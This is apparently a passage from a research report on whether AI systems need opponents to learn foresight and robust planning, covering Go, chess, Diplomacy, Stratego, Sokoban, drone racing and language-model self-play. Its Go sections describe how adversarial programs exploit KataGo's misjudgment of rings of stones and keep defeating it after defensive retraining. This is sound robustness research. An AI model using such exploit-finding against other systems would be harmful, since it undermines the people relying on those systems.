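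The ablation experiments were much smaller than the full training run. They used one map and one race and stopped after 10 billion steps, so the score of 149 doesn't show that self-play without human data would never have worked. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat professionals without learning from human games, although its developers supplied hand-designed rewards and simplified some of the rules. The test opponents in the StarCraft ablations also came from AlphaStar's training, which began with human games, so agents used to human-like strategies may have an advantage in the ratings. The combined agents also had more training than the pure imitator, so the 604-point gap between them can't be attributed to opponents alone.

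### One network, two teachers

In Go, training without human data gave the opposite result. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, whereas earlier versions had first learned from thousands of human games (Google DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compared its network with a second one of the same design, trained to predict moves in recorded games. Both networks guided a search through possible continuations when choosing a move.

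The human-trained player was stronger at the start, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, the self-taught network was still worse at predicting professionals' moves, with 49.0% accuracy against 54.3% for the network trained on human games. Yet it was better at predicting who would win a professional game, which is closer to foresight than predicting the customary move. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although it had not trained on any human games.

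Adding human data at the start of self-play did not help either. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Go may suit self-play from scratch better than StarCraft because a player has at most 362 options on a turn, and even a random game ends with a winner. The program is also given the exact rules, so it can calculate the position that follows each move.

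Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and with search it reached 5,185. Much of its foresight therefore came from working through possible replies during the game and was not stored in the network. AlphaGo Zero also understood "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn these long forced sequences of captures early.

Search also complicates the comparison between the two networks. The self-taught network learned from moves chosen after 1,600 simulated continuations, while the human-trained network learned mostly from amateurs. So Silver and colleagues changed the quality of the teacher as well as the presence of an opponent. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to train a learner with an excellent teacher without letting it play any games.

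### Learning chess from an engine's judgments

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this in chess. It took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds about 15 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days to produce.

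Stockfish gives its judgments in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted a score *c* into a winning percentage with the formula

100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × *c*)).

A one-pawn advantage (*c* = 100) therefore converts to a winning percentage of about 59%, and a nine-pawn advantage, roughly a queen, to about 96%. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these percentages. Their largest version had 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It plays by estimating the winning percentage for each legal move and picking the move with the highest. It never played a game in training and does not examine sequences of future moves when it plays.

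This network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have just memorised the answers. The puzzles are close to a direct test of strategic foresight, because each requires a full series of correct moves and a later reply defeats a tempting wrong move.

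The difference was larger in head-to-head play. In a tournament among chess programs, the network had a rating of 2299, compared with 2470 for AlphaZero with a modest amount of search and 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from. At these ratings, Stockfish would be expected to take about 91% of the points against the network. The network beat AlphaZero's networks when they played without search, but those were about a tenth of its size. Leela Chess Zero, a later program trained through self-play, reached 2418 without search.

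The network's rating of 2895 also includes some help from Stockfish, an engine with search, but only in games that were already nearly won. The network receives only the current position as input, so it cannot plan to avoid a draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly good positions, it rates many moves as equally certain to win and could switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever both programs rated all of them above 99%.

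Against computer opponents on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. People tend to resign in lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish those games, and Lichess ratings for people and programs may not be comparable. A chess master who examined the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which computers may punish more severely than people do. If these mistakes are the main reason for the lower rating, the network's foresight is good on average but unreliable in the positions that a strong opponent would look for.

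The ChessBench model had no opponent in its training loop, so its result refutes the narrow claim that grandmaster-level play against people requires one. But Stockfish's search assumes an opponent who finds the best replies, so the model still learned from the results of billions of small contests, though it took part in none of them.

The positions also came from games between people who wanted to win, and Ruoss and colleagues trace Stockfish's evaluations to an earlier version built on human chess knowledge. In the wide sense, competition shaped almost all of the network's training data. The result still weakens the case that training requires real opponents, because the opponent inside Stockfish's search is a calculation, like the one that finds the right bluffing rate in Kuhn poker. Ruoss and colleagues also note that the method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do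 much better than that source.

### Outplaying the people in the recordings

A program trained to imitate people can in principle play better than they do, even without a strong engine to copy. Suppose half of the players find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly between two mistakes. A program that copies these frequencies is right half the time. One that always plays the most common move is right every time, because neither mistake is as common as the right move. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, the second program makes it every time. Imitation can therefore remove inconsistency, but it cannot add an insight that few of the players had.

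Imitators often play worse than the players they copy, as AlphaStar's did. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. It also describes an earlier method that lets an imitator look ahead before it moves, while discouraging it from straying far from human play. In Diplomacy, this method produced a much stronger player that still predicted human moves at least as well as the pure imitator. Lookahead at decision time can therefore supply some of the foresight that copying misses, without any self-play in training.

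A network's design seems to matter less than its training data. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model, a standard kind of language model, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess data. A smaller model, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White, was rated about 2000 as White but only 1301 overall. The recorded games taught it to play the engine's side, whereas self-play gives a learner experience of both sides.

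General-purpose language models have been weaker at chess than these specialists. Ruoss and colleagues measured GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, at a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. It presumably learned from game records in its training text. Newer models that reason at length before answering have not necessarily done better. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model rated against an engine was OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, at about 758, which is slightly above an average player and far below a master.

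*Game Arena* (2026) compared ten leading models from February 2026. On its internal scale, which does not correspond to human ratings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1325 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 773. The models differed little in the opening, where memorised moves help a lot, and much more in the middle and end of the game, where a player has to work out replies. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores understate what language models can do at the end of 2026.

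### When the pieces are hidden

Stockfish could label chess positions because both players see the whole board and each position has a definite value under best play. The same approach doesn't work in games with hidden information, such as the board game Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Boldly advancing a weak piece is a good bluff only if the player usually does the same with strong pieces. The value of a move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces, so an engine cannot evaluate a position from the arrangement of pieces alone.

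Before 2022, Stratego programs played at about the level of a human amateur. DeepMind's DeepNash then learned the game entirely through self-play, without human games or search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy stopped DeepNash from cycling through strategies. Once its play settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and training continued. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong players on the website Gravon and placed third in the all-time rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs, none of which it had trained against.

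A newer program, Ataraxos, achieved more at a much lower cost. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report spending only a few thousand dollars to train it. Ataraxos also learns from scratch through self-play. It then trains a second network on its own games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. During a match, it draws several plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves under each, and shifts toward the moves that do best on average.

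Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran of the game calls the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time between games to look for weaknesses, and earned money for each win or draw. The match was therefore a stronger test than a few games against strangers, but one expert playing 20 games is far from an exhaustive search for the opponent who could best exploit the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

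Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces only from games against itself, and its guesses were good enough to work against people. This supports the claim that self-play is enough to produce strategic foresight in a two-player zero-sum game with a lot of hidden information. It doesn't show that self-play is necessary, because Ataraxos's wins were against older programs and human champions, not a well-trained imitator with the same search.

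Self-play still produces very strong players in games of this kind. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings while it was deployed, and it beat the player the community regards as the best ever 189 games to 67.

### When the other players are people

Diplomacy is harder for self-play because its players need each other's help. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit often needs support from another player's unit to advance. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves.

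In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, through self-play without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, even though self-play without human data had failed badly in StarCraft. A Diplomacy player can also have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn. DORA searched them by repeatedly making small changes to promising sets of orders and keeping the ones that worked best against the opponent's likely play.

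In the full game, by contrast, a program trained on human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and DORA underperformed when one copy played with six programs trained on human games. DORA's foresight was accurate among copies of itself but misleading among players with other habits, because it had learned a sensible way to coordinate that none of them used. More self-play would not fix this, because self-play games contain no information about which conventions people follow.

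Starting self-play from an imitator helped, but the program still drifted away from strategies compatible with human play. In their later study, Bakhtin and colleagues kept human habits in the objective throughout. Each simulated player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the player's choices have moved from the human pattern and λ sets the price of moving. When λ is large the player acts like a typical person, and when it is small the player mostly pursues its own score.

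Suppose that on some turn people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, although B would gain 0.2 more in expected score. Once the planning calculation has settled, each order's probability is proportional to its human frequency multiplied by exp(score/λ). With λ = 1, the player chooses B 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1 this rises to 45%, and with λ = 0.05 to 86%. Bakhtin and colleagues drew λ at random for the players their program simulated during planning, to represent people who calculate more or less carefully. The program used a low λ for its own orders, so it chose strong responses to the human-like play it predicted.

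They called the result Diplodocus and tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. In 2022 Meta also built Cicero to play the full game, including negotiation, by combining this kind of planning with a language model trained on human players' messages. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average.

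Foresight in a game with partly shared interests therefore requires information that copies of the learner can't provide. Diplodocus learned from recordings of human Diplomacy games how people were likely to reply, including which of several workable conventions to expect. It then learned through self-play how to take advantage of those replies. Recordings of human games also improved AlphaStar, but mainly by helping it find strategies worth trying.

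### Predicting events and anticipating replies

Outside games, AI systems have become very good at a related task, forecasting, and bots built on language models now compete with professionals at estimating the probability of real events. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next contest in the series, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

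Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual human forecasters are still ahead. But other comparisons suggest that AI and top human forecasters have similar skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* defines its human benchmark by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

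These results show that a system can predict what competing governments, companies and politicians will do without facing them as opponents. The language models behind the bots were trained on a great deal of text about such competition. But in most of these questions, such as who will win an election, the bot's forecast does not affect the outcome.

A player in a game has to predict what will follow from the player's own choice. For each possible action *a*, the player needs the probability *P*(*b* | *a*) that the rival will reply with *b*, and the value *V*(*a*, *b*) of the result. The best action is the one with the largest sum, over all replies *b*, of

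*P*(*b* | *a*) × *V*(*a*, *b*).

The answer to an ordinary forecasting question is a single probability. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are closer to the forecasts a player needs. Alexander lists conditional questions among the tasks researchers have yet to test properly.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who acts on it. Suppose that whenever one petrol station has lowered its prices, the station across the road has done the same within a day. A forecaster who studies the records will correctly predict that the two cuts go together. But if both stations were responding to cheaper fuel from the same supplier, the records are little help in predicting what the second would do if the first cut its prices while costs stayed the same. It might do nothing or start a price war. To find out, the first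 station's owner has to try it or understand how the rival makes decisions.

A rival may also change its behavior to defeat a prediction. A forecaster who spots a rock-paper-scissors player's habit can exploit it only until the player notices. A bot in a forecasting contest faces no such penalty for revealing its predictions, because no opponent is trying to change the events to prove it wrong.

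## Can a system plan robustly without having faced an opponent?

A robust plan has to work when conditions change, such as when a road floods, and when opponents attack its weakest point. A system that handles floods well could still handle opponents badly, so evidence of one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the other.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle that requires thinking ahead, even though the player has no opponent. In the version studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025), an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

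Bush and colleagues trained a neural network on 250 million moves of Sokoban without giving it a simulator of the game or any built-in search. Such a network might learn to plan or might learn rules of thumb that look like planning from the outside, so they examined its internal calculations.

They first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal numbers. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. From these 32 numbers, one probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The right answers depended on moves the agent had not yet made, so the network was storing information about its own future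 actions. Across the whole board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The way the routes developed also resembled a search. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the stored routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

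A network could store a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the stored numbers to mean "never" along the short route and added a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits in the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. In the first layer, edits to box paths succeeded only 56.2% of the time, so the evidence is stronger for some parts of the network than for others.

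Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels (sets of numbers with one entry per square), 59 held parts of a path, such as "a box on this square will go left". Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%.

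The connections between these channels extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. The network learned to backtrack this way from the reward for solving levels.

The planning was robust to some changes. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied formed plans in levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Its planning method also solved a 40-by-40 level, but only after the researchers used their understanding of the network to make its path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer paths stable.

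Sokoban is an unusually clear test because a program generated the levels and no competitor produced the training data. It refutes even the wide form of the necessity claim, at least for planning in a puzzle with fixed rules. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks with a general design learn to plan in all kinds of environments.

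### Proofs that take hundreds of pages

Mathematics provides evidence about much longer plans. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems and compares mathematicians' shock to that of Go professionals after AlphaGo. Unlike playing Go, though, proving a theorem doesn't involve an opponent.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The system's agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started work, according to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post of the same title.

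A month later OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of them, a 199-page proof that restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

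Anyone who writes a long proof has to choose intermediate results before knowing whether they will hold or lead anywhere. Luck and brute-force search could turn up a single counterexample, but only 21% of the 372 results that Leech and colleagues analysed were counterexamples. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model solved roughly one in eleven. A failed attempt can still produce something useful. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

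These results would be a strong argument against the necessity claim if the models had trained without opponents, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on attempted problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but does not describe how the company trained the model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the drafts they had entered into its coding tool. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he got no answer about training. The company may have used only problems with checkable answers, or it may also have trained the model against a second model rewarded for finding flaws in its proofs.

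Proofs involve a worst case even without an opponent. To prove that a function is continuous, a mathematician has to show that for every tolerance ε, however small, there is a distance δ that keeps the function's value within that tolerance. The argument has to work for the hardest ε, just as a minimax move has to work against the best reply, so a model that writes such proofs is already reasoning about worst cases. But a theorem doesn't change while the model works on it, so mathematics is much better evidence of long planning than of coping with changed conditions.

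### What a second drone adds

Robots face changed conditions because no simulator matches the real world exactly. The drone-racing experiment by Pasumarti and colleagues tests both planning and robustness to such changes. In it, drones trained with a rival could fly a track that drones trained alone could not. The experiment covered all four combinations of one or two drones in training and a dense reward (for getting closer to the next gate) or a sparse one (for passing gates and finishing laps). Both rewards also included small penalties, such as for crashing.

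The lone drones flew 50 runs of three laps on each track in simulation:

| Track | Dense reward: runs completed | Average lap | Sparse reward: runs completed | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, open | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Simple, with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Harder, open | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Harder, with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

On the last track, the drones trained with the sparse reward finished a few single laps but never three in a row. So a lone drone could learn to fly fast or to get around obstacles, depending on its reward, but neither reward produced both skills on every track.

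The drones trained with the sparse reward and a rival had an average win rate of 91.17% across 12 match-ups, against three kinds of rival on four tracks. Their win rate was lower in three of these match-ups. On the simple open track, they won 62% of races against drones trained alone with the sparse reward and 66% against drones trained in pairs with the dense reward. On the harder open track, they won 84% against drones trained alone with the dense reward. Their win rate in the other nine match-ups averaged 98%. Many of the races they failed to win on the simple track ended in collisions or followed erratic flying by the other drone.

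Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure broadens the range of behaviors a drone discovers. Only the match-ups against drones trained alone with the same sparse reward test this directly, because the other opponents also had a different reward. Even in those match-ups, training with a rival also changed the incentive, since passing a gate earned the leader 10 points and the follower 5, and finishing a lap earned 50 points for first place and none for second.

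The lone drone was always in the lead, but it still had a small reason to hurry because later rewards count for less in training. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each of the simulator's 50 decisions per second, reaching a gate a tenth of a second late reduces the lone drone's 10 points to about 9.5. In a close race, the same delay can put the drone second and reduce the 10 points to about 4.8. That loss is more than ten times as large, and the difference is even greater at the end of a lap.

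A weaker incentive could explain why the lone drones with the sparse reward flew slower laps on open tracks than those with the dense reward, but it does not explain their crashes. On the harder track with obstacles, the lone drones with the sparse reward hit something 69 times in 50 runs, while flying slightly faster on average than they had on the same track without obstacles. If anything, a drone with less reason to hurry should have crashed less. This favors the view that training against a rival taught the drones something beyond speed.

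The drones may have learned something simple from the rival, however. They knew their own position but did not receive the positions of the obstacles, so they had to learn from experience where the obstacles were. A second drone in the way forces the first off its usual line, so the first sees more of the track. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that something similar made their drones sturdier in the real world, with the rival providing varied conditions. Selection also differed, because when two drones trained together, the experimenters kept only the one with the higher total reward.

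The drones trained in competition also lost less speed when they moved from simulation to real flight. Their average speed on the simple track changed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the lone drones with the dense reward, and they failed less often. Only they could complete the simple track with real obstacles. On the harder track without obstacles, they won two races against the lone drones with the dense reward and drew the third after a collision. But each real-world match-up had only three races. If two drones are equally good and no race is drawn, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three.

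A system can learn to race well against people without training against a rival. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone called Swift alone in simulation, rewarding it for progress toward the next gate. They also used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift then raced three human champions on a real track, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time of the contest.

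Swift had no information about whether it was ahead or behind, so it always flew as fast as it could. Human pilots could take fewer risks once they had a safe lead, as the drone trained by Pasumarti and colleagues did after its rival crashed. Some of Swift's losses came from collisions with the other drone. Training without an opponent was enough for Swift to beat champions on a track without obstacles, but it did not teach Swift how to race alongside another drone.

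### Traffic without enemies

Other agents play a larger role in driving, although most of them aren't trying to make anyone lose. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving system on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, without recordings of human drivers. Copies of the same network drove all the cars. Each car earned reward for reaching its own destination and lost reward for colliding or breaking traffic rules.

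Two cars that meet at a junction can't both go first, so their goals partly conflict. But a crash is bad for both, and neither benefits simply from delaying the other. The simulator also varied the reward from car to car, so the network drove some cautiously and others aggressively, and every car encountered a range of driving styles.

The system outperformed earlier ones on three standard driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In simulation, it averaged more than 17 years of continuous driving between incidents. Training with other agents helped, since a car alone on the road would never learn to merge. However, the system did not need a zero-sum objective, and its training did not include drivers who deliberately cause crashes.

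### Replacing the rival

If a rival helps mainly by varying the conditions, a developer can vary them directly. In domain randomisation, the simulator picks random values for properties such as friction, weight and sensor delay in each training run. The learner can't rely on any particular value, so it has to find behaviour that works across the whole range. Pasumarti and colleagues trained all their drones this way, with or without a rival.

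The range of simulated conditions can grow with the learner's skill. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers started with a single simulated environment and widened the range of a property, such as the size of the cube, whenever the network did well at the current limit. The resulting network could control a real robot hand, even when the experimenters put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which had been simulated in training. However, it solved the most thoroughly scrambled cubes only about 20% of the time. The method creates a curriculum automatically without an opponent, but people still have to decide which properties to vary.

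Another approach has a program design whole environments, such as mazes. A designer rewarded whenever the learner fails will soon produce mazes without an exit, which teach nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by training a second solver, the designer's ally, in the same mazes. They reward the designer with

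regret = (ally's score) − (learner's score).

The regret is 0 if a maze has no exit, because both solvers score 0, and also if it is trivially easy, because both score 1. If the ally solves a maze every time and the learner only one time in five, the regret is 0.8. The designer therefore looks for mazes that can be solved but that the learner has not yet mastered.

This designer is an opponent by the definition used here, because it gains when the learner does worse. So some systems that train on generated environments do have adversaries. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) describes an alternative in which no second agent gains from the learner's mistakes. It generates levels at random and returns more often to those where the learner's predictions of its own score were furthest off.

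A developer can also replace the incentive that a rival provides. Laterre, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, worked on packing problems, in which a program arranges items so that they take up as little space as possible. A score of 0.83 means little to a learner that doesn't know what is achievable. So they kept a list of the learner's recent scores and turned each new one into a win or a loss:

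reward = +1 if the score is above the threshold, −1 if it is below,

with a coin toss for ties. The threshold might be the 75th percentile of the recent scores. Suppose this is currently 0.80. A score of 0.83 is then a win. Once the learner has improved enough to push the threshold up to 0.90, the same score is a loss. The learner wins about a quarter of the time however good it gets, which keeps the useful mixture of successes and failures that evenly matched opponents provide. On the packing problems tested, the method beat standard heuristics and an ordinary tree search.

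The racing experiment lacks a comparison that would show what the rival's physical presence adds. Applying the same rule to a lone drone's recent lap times would provide one.

Of these substitutes, only the maze designer looks for the learner's weak points. A past score is only a number to beat, and random changes in friction don't target the spots where the robot is most likely to fall. The best evidence on how systems cope with opponents that look for weak points comes from Go.

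### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, and with a normal amount of search it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched through possible continuations, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own. It was therefore learning a best response to one particular player.

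These tests measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo with one visit, where KataGo plays without looking ahead. It still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, enough to play well above human level.

Human amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It defeats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones. A group dies when the other side fills every empty point next to it. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A human player would usually see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick and used it to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

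The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No single rating can capture this circle, because a single rating works only if a player who beats stronger opponents also beats weaker ones. KataGo's rating was accurate for the opponents it normally met, but it didn't reflect KataGo's terrible worst-case performance.

KataGo had played many millions of games against itself, so lack of experience with opponents can't explain the weakness. But those opponents were copies of KataGo that also failed to recognize the danger to a ring. They rarely attacked one, so the games rarely contained the positions that would have corrected the mistake. Without any further training, the same attacker also won a few games against other Go programs trained through self-play, so they share the weakness to some extent.

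Searching further ahead only partly helped KataGo. Search can correct a bad judgment if it reaches a position where the capture is obvious, but the attacker sets up the ring dozens of moves in advance. By the time the capture is within reach of the search, the game may already be lost.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, which at first seemed to work. Against a version from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo was limited to one search visit per move, and none of 400 when it searched further. If those 400 games had been a random sample of future games, we could have been about 95% confident that KataGo would lose fewer than one in a hundred.

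But the 400 games tested KataGo against only one opponent, which had learned to beat an older version. When Wang and colleagues resumed training that attacker against the updated program, the attacker learned to win again, and even won a game in which KataGo used 100,000 visits per move. It still relied on a ring of stones, but now built the ring near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had apparently learned to recognize the earlier examples without learning to judge rings in general.

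Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first, from KataGo's developer, added chosen positions to the training data. The second alternated many times between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small areas of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. This tested whether the old design caused the trouble with rings.

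Some of the defences protected well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on the ring. The transformer's failure makes it less likely that the old network design was the main cause and more likely that the problem lies in what self-play leaves out.

The developer kept adding new attacks to KataGo's training data, including positions from two further attackers in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, more oblong ring, and tested it against the May 2024 version of KataGo. With 65,536 visits per move, KataGo still lost 56% of the games, a real improvement on the 97% it lost with far less search. Tseng and colleagues think the extra training complicates the attacks and may narrow their range. The training did not remove the weakness, even though everyone involved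 knew what kind of position to look for.

These results count against the claim that training against opponents is sufficient for robust planning in the worst-case sense. Ordinary self-play made KataGo superhuman on average but left it open to a beginner's mistake. Adding attackers trained to find its faults, much like AlphaStar's exploiters, fixed only part of the problem. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program already plays better than any person. Less orderly settings allow more kinds of attack.

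The results don't establish that worst-case robustness requires training against opponents, because the experiments did not include a comparably strong program trained without them. A program trained on a stronger engine's evaluations might share that engine's weaknesses or have different ones. The results do suggest that a developer needs attackers to discover such weaknesses. KataGo had been superhuman for years before Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat it, and millions of ordinary games had not revealed the weakness.

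Researchers have calculated the best possible counter-strategy in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bets, but Go has far too many positions for them to do the same against KataGo and find out how exploitable it still is. They can only train one attacker after another, and when an attacker fails, they don't know whether KataGo is safe or the next attacker will succeed.

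## Does competing against itself improve a language model's reasoning?

KataGo's games against itself taught it only Go. A language model might apply more of what it learns from a game to other tasks, because it writes out its reasoning for both a poker hand and a mathematics problem. Several research groups have therefore trained language models on competitive games and then tested them on mathematics and science.

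### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three short games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, which is played with three cards, each player holds a card the other can't see. In a negotiation game, the players trade goods such as wheat and wood, which they value differently.

A single model plays both sides of a game, with a prompt that identifies its current side. On each turn, it writes out its reasoning and then a move. At the end of the game, the winning side scores 1 and the losing side −1, or both score 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the model.

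Whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average *b* of the scores *R* for each seat in each game, and the model learns from the difference:

new *b* = 0.95 × old *b* + 0.05 × *R*

advantage = *R* − *b*

If the average score is 0.4 for the player who moves first and −0.4 for the other, subtracting these averages makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues removed this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its math accuracy fell from 35% to 12%.

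Their main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. After about 25 hours of self-play, which included no mathematics problems, its average score on eight benchmarks had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%. Six of the benchmarks test mathematics, and the other two test science and general academic knowledge. They measure multi-step reasoning, which planning also requires, but provide little evidence about theory of mind or deception.

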